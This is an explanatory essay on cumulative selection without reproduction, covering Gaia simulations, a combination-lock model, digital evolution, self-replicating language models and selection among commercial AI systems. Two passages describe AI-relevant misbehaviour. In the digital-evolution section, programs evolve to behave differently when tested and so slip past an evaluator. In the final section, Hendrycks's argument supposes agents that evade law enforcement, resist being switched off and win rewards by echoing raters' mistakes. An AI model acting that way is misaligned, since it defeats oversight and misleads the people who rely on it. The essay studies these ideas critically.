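A computer can simulate many biospheres, which nature does not provide. Arthur and Nicholson (2019), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*, ran 1,000 simulated histories at a time to find out whether life as a whole would become more stable. Each organism in their model has a genome of 20 binary digits, which allows about a million species. At each step, the program picks an organism at random and copies it with a probability that depends on which other species are present, how crowded the world is and how other species have affected the environment. The program then picks another organism and kills it with a probability of 20%.

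In one set of runs, Arthur and Nicholson started with 500 organisms of several species and allowed no mutation. Among the surviving biospheres, the average population, the number of common species and the amount of life that the environment could support all rose over time, but only because the poorer biospheres had died out, as in the example of fragile and durable things. Arthur and Nicholson call this result "tautological Gaia" because observers will always find themselves on a planet where life has lasted, so its persistence explains little.

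They then replaced each biosphere that died out with a new random one. Late in these runs, nearly all the biospheres were stable, because unstable ones soon died out and were replaced. The replacements inherited nothing from the biospheres before them, so this process could find a stable arrangement but not improve it.

With mutation, individual biospheres did improve. Population and diversity grew on average, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and most runs lasted to the end. Occasionally a fast-growing mutant species upset the existing community, but these upheavals became less frequent because of a store of rare species. After an upheaval, a new community formed from the rare species and whatever remained of the old community, and the groups whose members helped one another grew fastest. A larger population then produced more rare species for the next recovery and was harder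 for a new mutant to disrupt.

Arthur and Nicholson compare this to a ball bouncing around a row of connected boxes, each larger than the one before. The ball leaves small boxes quickly and large ones slowly, so over time it tends to be in the larger boxes, although no force pushes it that way. On Earth, dormant microbes could provide the store of rare species, since some can revive after thousands of years or longer. Regions where species survive when the climate changes elsewhere could also provide it.

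Related simulations support the same conclusion. *An Entropic Model of Gaia* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2017) found that the environment could usually support more life when living things had shaped it. *What doesn't kill Gaia makes her stronger* (Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne, 2024) added external shocks that cut the environment's capacity for a set number of generations. The shocks made total extinction more likely, but the biospheres that survived tended to become more populous and stable than they would have been without a shock.

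These results count against Dawkins's claim that Gaia could not become better at lasting because it has no offspring or competitors. In the model, a single biosphere becomes better at lasting without any others to compete with. The results do not establish that Earth's history went this way. Gaia's supporters might also have hoped for a stronger result from the runs with mutation, where species had a helpful effect on the environment throughout, but the effect did not seem to grow.

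The simulations also do little to weaken the case for reproduction, because the organisms in them copy themselves. Arthur and Nicholson list ordinary Darwinian selection among the conditions for the improvement they found, along with occasional upheavals and a store of diversity. Arthur and Wilkinson think it does not matter whether biologists call the result Darwinian, since the name does not affect whether persistence explains anything in nature. Arthur now makes the separate argument that adaptations can build up with no reproduction, even among the parts.

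## Can one system adapt by changing itself, without offspring?

Arthur's argument rests on cumulative selection, in which each step starts from what earlier steps kept. A system can adapt in this way, with or without offspring, if it meets three conditions:

1. Its features vary at random over time (random variation).
2. Some of its states last longer than others (differential persistence).
3. Each new state keeps enough of the one before it for gains to add up (memory).

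Together these produce a loop in which the system changes at random, then soon changes again unless the new state lasts well. When a state does last, later changes start from there. The system comes to spend most of its time in states that last, although it has no rivals and nothing in it aims at lasting.

Part of the idea dates from the late 1940s, when Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of self-regulating machines, built one called the homeostat. As *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (Lenton, 2025) describes the principle, an unstable system keeps changing until it happens on a stable arrangement, and then stays there. Such a system tends to become more stable over time only if it has memory, which the randomly replaced biospheres in the Gaia simulations lacked.

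### A lock with 23 wheels

Arthur's main example is a combination lock, adapted from a program in Dawkins's 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. The lock has 23 wheels with 26 letters each, and it opens when they spell METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, a line from *Hamlet* without the spaces. Dawkins's program bred copies of the phrase, but Arthur spins the wheels of a single lock, once a second.

Someone who spins every wheel on each try will need 26^23 tries on average, which would take about 10^25 years. That is roughly a quadrillion times the age of the universe.

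Now suppose that the person leaves a wheel alone once it shows the right letter, but has to find the letters in order from left to right. The first wheel takes 26 tries on average. Each later wheel adds only 25, because it has a 1 in 26 chance of coming right on the same try as the wheel before it. The total is 26 + 22 × 25 = 576 tries, or just under ten minutes. For L wheels, each with a chance p of landing on the right letter, the formula is

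ordered search = L/p − (L − 1)

If the letters can come in any order, the person can work on all the wheels at once. With 23 wheels wrong, one of them comes right after about 26/23 tries, the next after another 26/22, and so on down to the last wheel, which takes 26. These add up to about 97 tries, a little over a minute and a half. Arthur's approximation for the sum is

unordered search ≈ (ln L + 0.577)/p

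With 46 wheels, the ordered search would take 1,151 tries and the unordered one about 115, but the number of tries for blind guessing would be squared. Arthur uses this difference to define cumulative selection, requiring that the time to find an adaptation grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of steps.

The order of changes matters only if some of the half-finished states don't work. In a puzzle invented by Lewis Carroll, the player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time. If any string of letters is allowed, HEAD becomes TAIL in four changes. If every step has to be a real word, Arthur's route takes five: HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. Evolution has a similar constraint, because every intermediate form has to be able to live. Arthur expects most real cases to fall between the two versions of the puzzle, with several workable routes but many dead ends.

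Making many blind tries is a poor substitute for memory. A billion blind tries are enough to find a target of about six letters, and a billion people making a billion tries each could expect to find one of only about twelve. Arthur uses this reasoning against the suggestion that Earth, as one of perhaps a trillion planets in the galaxy, has stayed fit for life by luck. By the same arithmetic, a trillion random tries would find a target of about eight letters. The argument is weaker if many different arrangements of life and environment would do equally well, which Arthur leaves open.

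### How much forgetting is too much

Memory does not have to be perfect. Suppose that the person sometimes spins a right wheel by mistake, with probability ν for each wheel at each try. If the letters can come in any order, each wheel will eventually be right a fraction 1/(1 + 25ν) of the time. Arthur calls the highest rate of mistakes at which the search still works the error threshold, and for this lock it is

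ν = 1/(25 × 22) = 1/550

At that rate each wheel is right about 96% of the time, and all 23 are right at once a little over a third of the time. If the person makes mistakes with 1% of the right wheels, all 23 are right on about one try in 170. At 10%, this happens on one try in three trillion, or once in 100,000 years. The threshold also falls as the phrase gets longer, so a more complicated adaptation requires a more reliable memory.

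For letters that must come in order, Arthur's formula gives a threshold of 4.3%, which seems far too high. The formula depends only on whether a very long run of right letters would still average 23 after one more try. But at 4.3%, a person with 20 right letters would have a 57% chance of losing at least one of them on the next try, along with every letter to its right, and less than a 2% chance of gaining one. An ordered search should need a better memory than an unordered one, because early mistakes lose more letters.

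### Natural selection as a special case

Arthur recovers Lewontin's conditions by treating a whole population as the system. For a population of finches, the state could be a list of all the birds' beak sizes. Random variation means the birds differ and mutation keeps adding differences. Differential persistence means some mixes of beak sizes last longer than others. If small beaks are an advantage, a population in which 90% of the birds have them will change more slowly than one in which 50% do. Memory means chicks resemble their parents, so the mix moves steadily towards small beaks instead of changing erratically.

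The second condition fits less closely than the other two. Small beaks, like the variant with a ten per cent advantage, would spread slowly both when rare and when common, so a population changes about as slowly when 10% of the birds have them as when 90% do. Predicting whether small beaks will become more or less common still requires knowing which birds leave more young.

Some kinds of change don't meet Arthur's conditions. An eye colour that doesn't affect survival or reproduction can spread by chance, but it has no advantage over other colours. Weathering turns granite into a beach by dissolving the feldspar and mica and leaving the quartz, but it only sorts what was already in the rock. The same is true of a population of fragile and durable things that never change.

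### Who knows which letters are right?

A real combination lock gives no sign until every letter is right, so its owner would have to guess blindly. The person in Arthur's example gets 23 separate answers at every try. Those answers come from an evaluator, meaning a test or judge that decides which variants of a system stay, and the search would not work without it.

Arthur replies that the target phrase is only a way of asking how long evolution would take to reach something as unlikely as an eye, not a goal of evolution. This answers the charge of giving evolution a goal, but it doesn't show that a system with half an adaptation lasts any longer than one with none. Arthur calls an adaptation complex if a blind search would take unreasonably long to find it, so 23 A's in a row are as complex as the line from *Hamlet*. Either is an adaptation only if it makes the system last longer, which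 has to be checked separately for each system.

In some systems, the physical consequences of a state can determine whether it lasts. Daisyworld, a model that Andrew Watson and Lovelock published in 1983, describes a planet with black daisies, which warm it by absorbing sunlight, and white daisies, which cool it by reflecting sunlight. When the planet is too hot, black daisies make it hotter and so limit their own growth, which is why mixes with many white daisies last and those with many black ones don't. A state can last without being the best one for the daisies, though. If there are only black daisies, the planet settles at a temperature above the one at which they grow best.

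Daisies reproduce, however, and so do the living parts of Arthur's other natural examples. The aspen grove Pando can become denser on good soil because new shoots come up within 30 or 40 metres of existing ones, but each shoot grows from an older one. Physics provides a natural case with no reproduction at any level. Lenton gives the example of type II superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance. As a magnetic field gradually enters them, they can move through a series of increasingly stable arrangements, though this process has produced nothing as intricate as an eye.

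### Is one system enough?

Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that selection can act on a population of things that survive without reproducing, and that a trait can acquire a function this way even if it began as a by-product. But they think the argument fails for a single system, because a chance change that helps something last counts as an adaptation only if selection among many such things preserved it. The rule that led Thomas and colleagues to exclude the biosphere would also exclude the lock.

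Arthur agrees that a single system does not undergo natural selection. Improvements can still accumulate in one, as they plainly can in the lock, and none of the waiting times depends on a second lock. The lock's earlier settings take the place of rivals, because the present setting is there partly as a result of outlasting them.

A single fatal change ends a lone system, whereas a population can replace the members it loses. Arthur assumes that no change is fatal. If each try instead had a 1% chance of destroying the lock, the lock would have a 38% chance of surviving 97 tries and only a 0.3% chance of surviving 576. A population can also test many changes at once. With 26 copies of the lock, there is a 64% chance that at least one will find the next correct letter in a given round of tries, and the others can then copy it.

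Arthur points out that the person only has to spin the lock's wheels, not destroy the lock and make a new one, though one might still say that the lock reproduces, with each setting as the parent of the next. In a lottery version of the example, which Arthur takes from the philosopher Karen Neander, it makes no difference whether the player copies the right numbers to a new ticket or rewrites the wrong ones on the old ticket. The distinction also matters little on a computer, where saving an edited file over the original has the same result as making an edited copy and deleting the original.

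But if each of these changes counted as reproduction, the usual measure of fitness would rank worse settings above better ones, because they would reproduce faster. A setting with no right letters is replaced by a better one after 1.7 tries on average, while one with 22 right letters lasts for 26. Papale's broad definition of reproduction, which Zhang and Li quote, also requires multiplication, and there is still only one lock at the end of the search.

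### Training a neural network

Arthur's most practical example is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one to tell cats from dogs, developers choose a loss function, which measures how far its answers are from the correct ones. In the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, the training program takes a random sample of pictures and calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

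s → s − η∇L

Here s is the current parameters, ∇L is the gradient (the list of those calculated changes), and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

Arthur matches this to the three conditions. The random samples make the parameters vary. A network with a large loss has a large gradient and changes quickly, while one close to the best settings changes slowly, so good states last longer. A small learning rate provides memory, because each step only slightly changes what earlier steps achieved. One network can therefore acquire an ability without copies or offspring.

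In *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021), Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues also class stochastic gradient descent as a form of selection, with the loss function as the counterpart of fitness. But they make replication one of their principles of evolution, because it lets long-term memory build up across generations. They note that this principle excludes imaginary beings such as the single living ocean that covers a planet in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*.

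Training fits Arthur's conditions less well than the lock does. A small gradient does not guarantee a small loss, since a network can get stuck where its answers are poor but no slight change improves them. The changes are also not really random. Suppose a network has one parameter, s, that starts at 0, and the loss is (s − 3)². With a learning rate of 0.1, s moves to 0.6, then 1.08, then 1.46, closing a fifth of the remaining distance to 3 at each step. The program never tries a change and rejects it. A method closer to the lock would change s at random and undo the change if the loss rose.

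Arthur admits that the gradient biases the changes but sees little harm in including biased searches, comparing them to selective breeding. The comparison is weak because breeders choose among animals whose differences arose without regard to what the breeders wanted, whereas the gradient determines the direction of a change before it happens. Random sampling adds some noise to the direction, but most of the improvement comes from calculating the gradient.

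The network also depends on an outside evaluator. Developers choose the loss function, and the training program applies it, much as the researcher in Charbonneau's thought experiment counts the surviving bacteria and makes the next batch. Training is good evidence that one system can gain complex abilities without offspring, but much weaker evidence that it can do so by random change and persistence alone.

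Some systems may be able to adapt without offspring or selection. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) describes networks that adjust their internal connections in a way equivalent to associative learning. Such a network can store and recall several patterns, generalise from them and solve problems with many constraints. Gene networks and ecosystems could in principle do the same. If they do, natural selection might sometimes preserve adaptations it did not produce.

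### Changes made with foresight

Arthur hesitates to call cumulative selection "learning" because nobody learns French by speaking gibberish to French people until they reply. The condition of random variation excludes a student who looks up a word before saying it, a person who reads the lock's phrase off a slip of paper and sets all 23 wheels at once, and a system that works out which change to its own design will help and makes only that change. How quickly they succeed depends on how good their information is, which Arthur's formulas leave out. Arthur could relax the condition to include them, as with neural networks, but "cumulative selection" would then cover almost any process that improves something step by step, including ordinary engineering.

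## What happened when computer programs were left to reproduce?

A program that copies itself with occasional random errors can evolve without foresight and without anyone scoring its variants, as long as the copies compete for something, such as memory or processing time. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) describes such a system, called Tierra. In most earlier simulations of evolution, the simulator copied whatever met the researcher's criteria. Ray thought this could never be as creative as natural selection, because the simulated organisms could not evolve their own ways of succeeding. Computer viruses copy themselves, but Ray did not expect them to evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it.

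### Tierra

Ray ran Tierra's programs on a simulated computer, which kept them from spreading to real ones. Its language was also more forgiving than a real computer's. The memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray put in a single program of 80 instructions, which measured its own length, reserved a block of memory that long and copied itself into it. The copies took turns on the processor. When the memory was 80% full, with about 375 programs, the simulator started deleting them, generally oldest first, though it deleted programs that made many errors sooner.

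The simulator also changed one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, or one error in every 12 to 31 copies of the first program. It also changed bits anywhere in memory at a lower rate, so no program could last forever, even if the simulator never deleted it.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. In one case, a mutation turned the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then measured its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring had no copying routine. They could still reproduce because Tierra let programs run their neighbours' code, but not overwrite it. They didn't directly harm their hosts, but they were shorter and so took less time to copy.

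Programs of 79 instructions that resisted these parasites then became common, but parasites of 51 instructions sometimes got around the resistance. Other programs evolved code that took over the processor of any parasite that ran it, so that the parasite copied them instead of itself. This drove the parasites to extinction. The survivors were closely related, and some of their descendants, 61 instructions long, could reproduce only next to similar programs. Programs of 27 instructions later exploited these groups by sitting between two neighbours and intercepting the signals that passed between them. Ray had written only the first program, and he did not design any of these relationships into it.

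The size of the programs that evolved depended on how the simulator divided processor time. When every program got turns of equal length, shorter programs reproduced more often. The smallest that evolved had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the first program, according to the University of Delaware's magazine *Messenger*. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that when the rule favoured large programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. When the rule favoured neither large nor small programs, they stayed near 80 instructions for a long time and then, within one or two million steps, gave way to programs of 400 to 800. In every run, selection favoured the programs that left the most descendants, but this alone does not predict how large they would be.

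A run of 15 billion steps produced a subtler improvement. The first program copied one instruction on each pass through a loop, then checked whether it had finished and jumped back to the start. A program from the end of the run copied three instructions on each pass, a technique human programmers also use, and so avoided two-thirds of the checks and jumps.

### Complex functions in Avida

Most of the adaptations in Tierra helped programs copy themselves. In Avida, a later system, programs can also earn processing time by doing logical operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how selection builds complicated traits.

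Programs ran faster if they could perform any of nine functions. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but couldn't perform any of the functions. This program had 50 instructions, 35 of which were filler. Each new copy overwrote either its parent or a program in a neighbouring space, so the population stayed the same size. Copies of the first program had an average of 0.225 mutations.

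After nearly 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. In another 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and none evolved it, although these populations tried more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). As with the combination lock, success depended on feedback for partial progress. However, no particular simpler function was necessary. When the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two of them, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

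In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced in most detail, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps, of which 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The mutation just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs carried this mutation, but one of them had the offspring that first performed EQU. When the researchers reversed the mutation, EQU disappeared. So an adaptation can evolve through a harmful mutation, provided the next step comes before the lineage dies out.

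Avida is good evidence that cumulative selection among self-copying programs can build complex functions. But the functions evolved because the researchers gave extra processing time to programs that performed them. Without that reward, a program that performed logic operations would only have taken longer to copy itself.

### Survival of the flattest

The fastest copier does not always win, even when every program runs in the same environment. A copy helps its lineage only if it still works, and some programs survive mutation better than others. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) tested how much this matters in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*. They evolved two populations from each of 40 digital ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the winning program from the low-mutation population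 copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the winner from the high-mutation population. When the two programs in each of these 12 pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower copier won in every pair once the rate was high enough.

The name comes from a picture in which similar programs lie close together on a map and height stands for copying speed. The fast copier sits on a tall, narrow peak, where a small step in almost any direction leads steeply down. The slow one sits on a low, broad hill, where most mutants copy nearly as well as their parent. Harris gives a formula for smooth, bell-shaped peaks:

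long-run growth factor = f × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

Here f is the height of the peak, d is the number of directions in which a program can vary, and ν is the square of the ratio of the typical mutation size to the peak's width. With no mutation, ν is zero and the growth factor is f. As mutations get larger relative to the peak's width, the part in brackets shrinks because more offspring land on the slopes.

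Suppose the tall peak has a height of 3 and a width of 1, the low one has a height of 2 and a width of 3, and programs can vary in two directions. If the typical mutation has a size of 0.1, the growth factors are 2.71 for the tall peak and 1.93 for the low one. If it has a size of 1, they are 1.15 and 1.44, so the slow copiers on the low peak take over. With 20 directions, the low peak would win even with mutations of size 0.1, by 1.43 to 1.10, because there are more ways to fall off the tall one.

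Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* also reports it in neural networks that copy themselves, where lethal mutations became rarer as the networks evolved. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* treats tolerance of mutation as a component of fitness, alongside copying speed, although the phrase "survival of the flattest" can suggest that fitness has stopped mattering. Treating tolerance this way seems right, because the slow copiers leave more working descendants and so are fitter by any measure that includes later generations, such as Pence and Ramsey's.

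### An experimenter tries to stop faster copying

According to a first-hand account in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), Charles Ofria, who worked on both of these studies, once tried to prevent all selection for copying speed so that he could study tolerance of mutation separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

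Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They seemed not to reproduce in the test, but they reproduced faster than their ancestors in the main environment.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. Copying rates kept rising, though less than before, because programs evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. The system tested only new mutants, so a program that passed could leave many unmutated descendants without another test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main environment and deleting any program that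 outpaced its ancestors.

Ofria's rule deleted variants that copied themselves quickly under test conditions and left those that did so only elsewhere, so the second kind spread without any program having to recognize the test. Lehman and colleagues give no measurements for this case, but it illustrates a general difficulty with evaluators. The test was meant to decide which programs stayed, but their numbers also depended on what they did after passing it.

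### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and the Avida researchers wrote their first self-copying programs by hand. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random code instead. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each, in a minimal programming language where only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, they joined random pairs of strings end to end, ran each pair as one program, and then separated the halves. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner. The number of strings stayed the same throughout, and they were not scored.

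In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. They did so about as often when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues switched off random mutation. In runs of only 128 rounds, they took over 3 times in 1,000. Even when the researchers planted a working self-copier, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time, since another program could overwrite it before it spread. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arose mostly through programs rewriting themselves and one another, rather than through luck or random mutation.

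*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, revised this conclusion. The first study had detected self-copiers only once they took over. With a test that recognised individual self-copiers, the team found the first one in the original system after about 5 million programs on average. Completely random strings took 29 million, but random strings in which half of the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. So interaction between programs is not an especially good way to find self-copiers, though it is necessary for them to spread, because a program has to overwrite others to multiply.

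Reproduction took over without any reward for it because a string that does nothing lasts only until another program overwrites it, unlike the immortal plants that keep their places on a full hillside. Copying is the best protection against being overwritten in such a system. But reproduction is not inevitable in every programming language. In a language with only one type of instruction, the shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write filled 60 of a program's 64 bytes. Self-copiers spread when the team planted them, but none arose from random code in billions of program runs.

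### Language models that reproduce

Today's language models are vastly larger than these programs, and they have more than one way to reproduce. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, compares five:

| Method | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the model's file | All the parameters, exactly | None | Multiplies but can't evolve |
| Write a description from which software trains a new model | The description | Errors in writing it | Evolves by selection |
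| Copy the parameters with random changes | The changed parameters | The copying program | Dies out, stops mutating or improves slightly |
| Teach a new model from the parent's output | The description and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing | Keeps the description but loses much of the knowledge |
| Copy the file and train the copy further | The parameters and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | Not tested |

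The description-based method follows the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal that a self-reproducing machine should use a description of itself twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as something to copy into it. An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote Hintze's first description, which was 1,791 bytes long. Outside software ran the description as a program, which built a small language model with about 1.2 million parameters and trained it to recite the description. The software then prompted the model and used whatever it wrote as the next generation's description.

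Hintze followed one line for three generations and took 20 offspring descriptions from each model. Of each 20, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The errors in the rest were all fatal. For instance, one misspelled the name under which the program should have saved the new model, so the software couldn't find it. In a version with extra text that did nothing, a harmless error survived. All 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

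A longer description would be harder to copy exactly. If each byte had the same independent chance of error as before, only about 4% of the copies of a description ten times as long would be exact. This is the same problem as the error threshold for the combination lock.

### What selection changed

To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started a population of 100 from a poor copier, which reproduced exactly only about 5.5% of the time. Each model had the same amount of computation. It used part of this for its own training and the rest to produce offspring, so models that needed less computation to train had more offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose to 92%.

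Two mutations accounted for most of the change. The first made training use more resources, which reduced the number of offspring from 24 to 21, but 12 of the 21 were exact copies, compared with 2 of the 24. The mutation spread because more of these offspring could reproduce in turn.

In an earlier experiment, Hintze chose parents in proportion to how little training they used, regardless of whether their offspring could reproduce. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation. Like fruit flies with the "grandchildless" mutation, the mutant had offspring but no grandchildren, so counting only its offspring overstated its reproductive success.

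Hintze also followed single lines of descent for longer, keeping the better offspring at each step. In a line selected for efficient and accurate copying, the resources used per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. Its description included a short story that had no function, and over 300 steps the story shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, much as Spiegelman's RNA lost the parts it no longer needed. Another line carried 100 facts that had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model answered 84 of the questions about them correctly.

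A third line had to play a simple game, catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. It started at the level of random play and reached a perfect score in 107 steps. Its description included code that varied the part that played the game and left the rest unchanged. The selection rule did not protect this code, and by step 97 the code had damaged itself.

Large models are much harder to rebuild. Hintze trained a new model on the output of Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial-grade model with 0.6 billion parameters. The training used 2 billion tokens (pieces of words) and took about two days on a data-centre chip. The new model could pass on the description, but its scores on standard tests beat guessing by only about a third as much as the original's did. Copying the original file would have preserved everything and taken almost no computing time.

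### When copying becomes exact

Exact copies have no differences for selection to act on. A program can spread to millions of computers through perfect copying, as commercial AI models do, without evolving. If several different programs multiply this way, selection can still make some more common than others, but it can't produce anything new.

Hintze argues that selection itself can lead to exact copying. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a variant that makes fewer errors usually leaves more working offspring. Suppose mutation kills 5% of the offspring of ordinary programs, and a new variant never mutates. If the two are otherwise equal, the ratio of variant to ordinary programs grows by a factor of 1/0.95 per generation, and the variant goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 180 generations. Rare useful mutations may benefit the population more in the long run,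 but they help the ordinary programs only if they occur before the variant has taken over.

The same pressure acts on organisms, but it can't eliminate their copying errors. Greater accuracy takes more time and energy, and once errors are rare, the benefit of reducing them further is so small that chance outweighs it. A computer can copy a file exactly without extra time or energy.

In Hintze's experiments with models that copied their own parameters, each model wrote a program that made the copy, changed a few parameters at random and also contained a player for the block game. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The average score rose from 50% to no more than 60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out as damage to the copying program built up. Twelve survived because the same two-character error, which arose independently in each,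 disabled the line of code that made the mutations. From then on, the models copied themselves exactly. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 new populations died out.

The evidence is limited to very small models, and populations stopped mutating only at the highest of the four rates. Hintze's models could evolve to stop mutating because they carried the code that caused their mutations, whereas in Tierra and Avida the simulator imposed the errors. Whether selection can end variation therefore depends on whether the programs control their own error rate.

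Variation can come from sources other than copying errors. Ray found that once a Tierra population was complex enough, it kept evolving even without imposed mutations, because parasites copied inaccurately and mixed pieces of code from different programs. In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, random strings also rewrote one another without mutation. Exact copying ends evolution only if nothing else changes the code between copies.

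A language model could combine exact copying with deliberate change. It would copy its file, then train the copy on texts that it also alters and passes on. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification", after the pre-Darwinian idea that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. Hintze knows of no experiment that has tried it in full.

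## What decides which AI systems are copied and kept today?

Hintze's models could reproduce because outside software ran whatever they wrote. Most commercial AI systems lack such software. People copy, run, modify and shut down these systems, so which ones spread depends on what those people want and how well they can tell whether they are getting it.

People can also copy one part of an AI system without the rest:

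| What people copy | What it is | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file that holds a model's parameters | The developer, or anyone at all if the developer has published the file |
| Adapters | Small files that change how a model behaves | Companies and hobbyists who customise models |
| Agent code | Software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks | Programmers and their employers |
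| Prompts and personas | Instructions to a model, and the characters it plays | Users, and the websites where they post |
| Training data and methods | The texts, tests and techniques for making a model | Developers, including rivals |

A company can replace the model inside an agent and keep the code, or give an old prompt to a new model. Developers also borrow from one another, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?*, much as bacteria pick up genes from unrelated bacteria. A new model may therefore have no parent in the usual sense. But Hendrycks (2023) notes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. He counts this as enough heredity for natural selection.

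### Chosen, run and paid for

Copying a model's file costs very little, so the number of copies is a poor measure of its success. A model stored in only a few data centres may answer questions from hundreds of millions of people, while one that a million people have downloaded but never opened has no effect. In Tierra, every program got turns on the processor automatically. A commercial model gets computing time only if somebody chooses it, runs it and pays for it, and getting that time takes the place of having offspring.

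Suppose two companies start by spending the same amount on running their models, and both put all their income back into computing. One model earns $1.30 for each dollar spent and the other earns $1.20. After 12 rounds, the first will have 2.6 times as much computing as the second, because (1.3/1.2)^12 is about 2.6. But if investors then tripled the second company's budget, its model would have more computing than the first. Investors may do this because they expect the model to earn more later, so forecasts can affect which AI systems spread, and this has no parallel among wolves or bacteria.

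A model can also influence its successors after its developer shuts it down. If the developer trains the next model on the old model's conversations that users rated highly, the new model will tend to have whatever traits earned those ratings, such as accuracy or charm.

### Does competition favour selfish systems?

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI development already meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He also argues that competition between companies and between armies will overwhelm developers' efforts to make AI safe, and that selection usually favours selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here means that a system's behaviour spreads its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Male lions are selfish in this sense when they kill another male's cubs and then mate with the mother.

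In one of Hendrycks's examples, most companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, but some tell them not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent can also break the law when it is profitable, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. An agent that is easy to switch off is less likely to last than one that a company has come to depend on. Agents can also gain by only seeming useful. If people reward answers that sound right to them, and the AI system knows more than they do, they will sometimes reward it for repeating their mistakes.

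In the example of the law-breaking agent, the outcome depends on the penalties. Suppose that breaking a rule earns $10,000 and the authorities catch one offence in a hundred. With a fine of $500,000, an offence still earns $5,000 on average, but with a fine of $2 million it loses $10,000. At the higher fine, an agent that judged the odds correctly would obey the law and do as well as its law-abiding rival, while one that underestimated the risk of being caught would do worse. So competition favours law-breaking only where enforcement is weak or fines are small, and governments can change both.

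Hendrycks also cites the history of chess programs. Engineers could inspect the rules that IBM's Deep Blue followed when it beat the world champion in 1997. Later programs such as AlphaZero learned to play by themselves and were stronger, but their decisions are much harder to explain. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence for the spread of selfishness, partly because Hendrycks uses the word so broadly. He counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people without work, a standard that a mechanical loom would also meet.

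### Dogs and their breeders

People choose which AI systems to keep, but Hendrycks argues that competition constrains their choices, so the results may not follow human wishes. For example, market pressure can lead a company to pick the most profitable system instead of the safest. Hendrycks therefore sees little use in separating artificial selection from natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich accept that both meet Lewontin's conditions and consider the choice of name a verbal matter, but they think the difference is essential for predicting which traits will evolve. By their definition, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. In dogs, the main example, breeders have favoured meekness and obedience in many breeds, and people often kill dogs that attack humans or prevent them from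 breeding. Dogs compete to reproduce, as wolves do, but aggression makes them less likely to succeed.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated in this sense. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 made varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. Developers also generally try to remove signs of deceit or hunger for power. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for killing.

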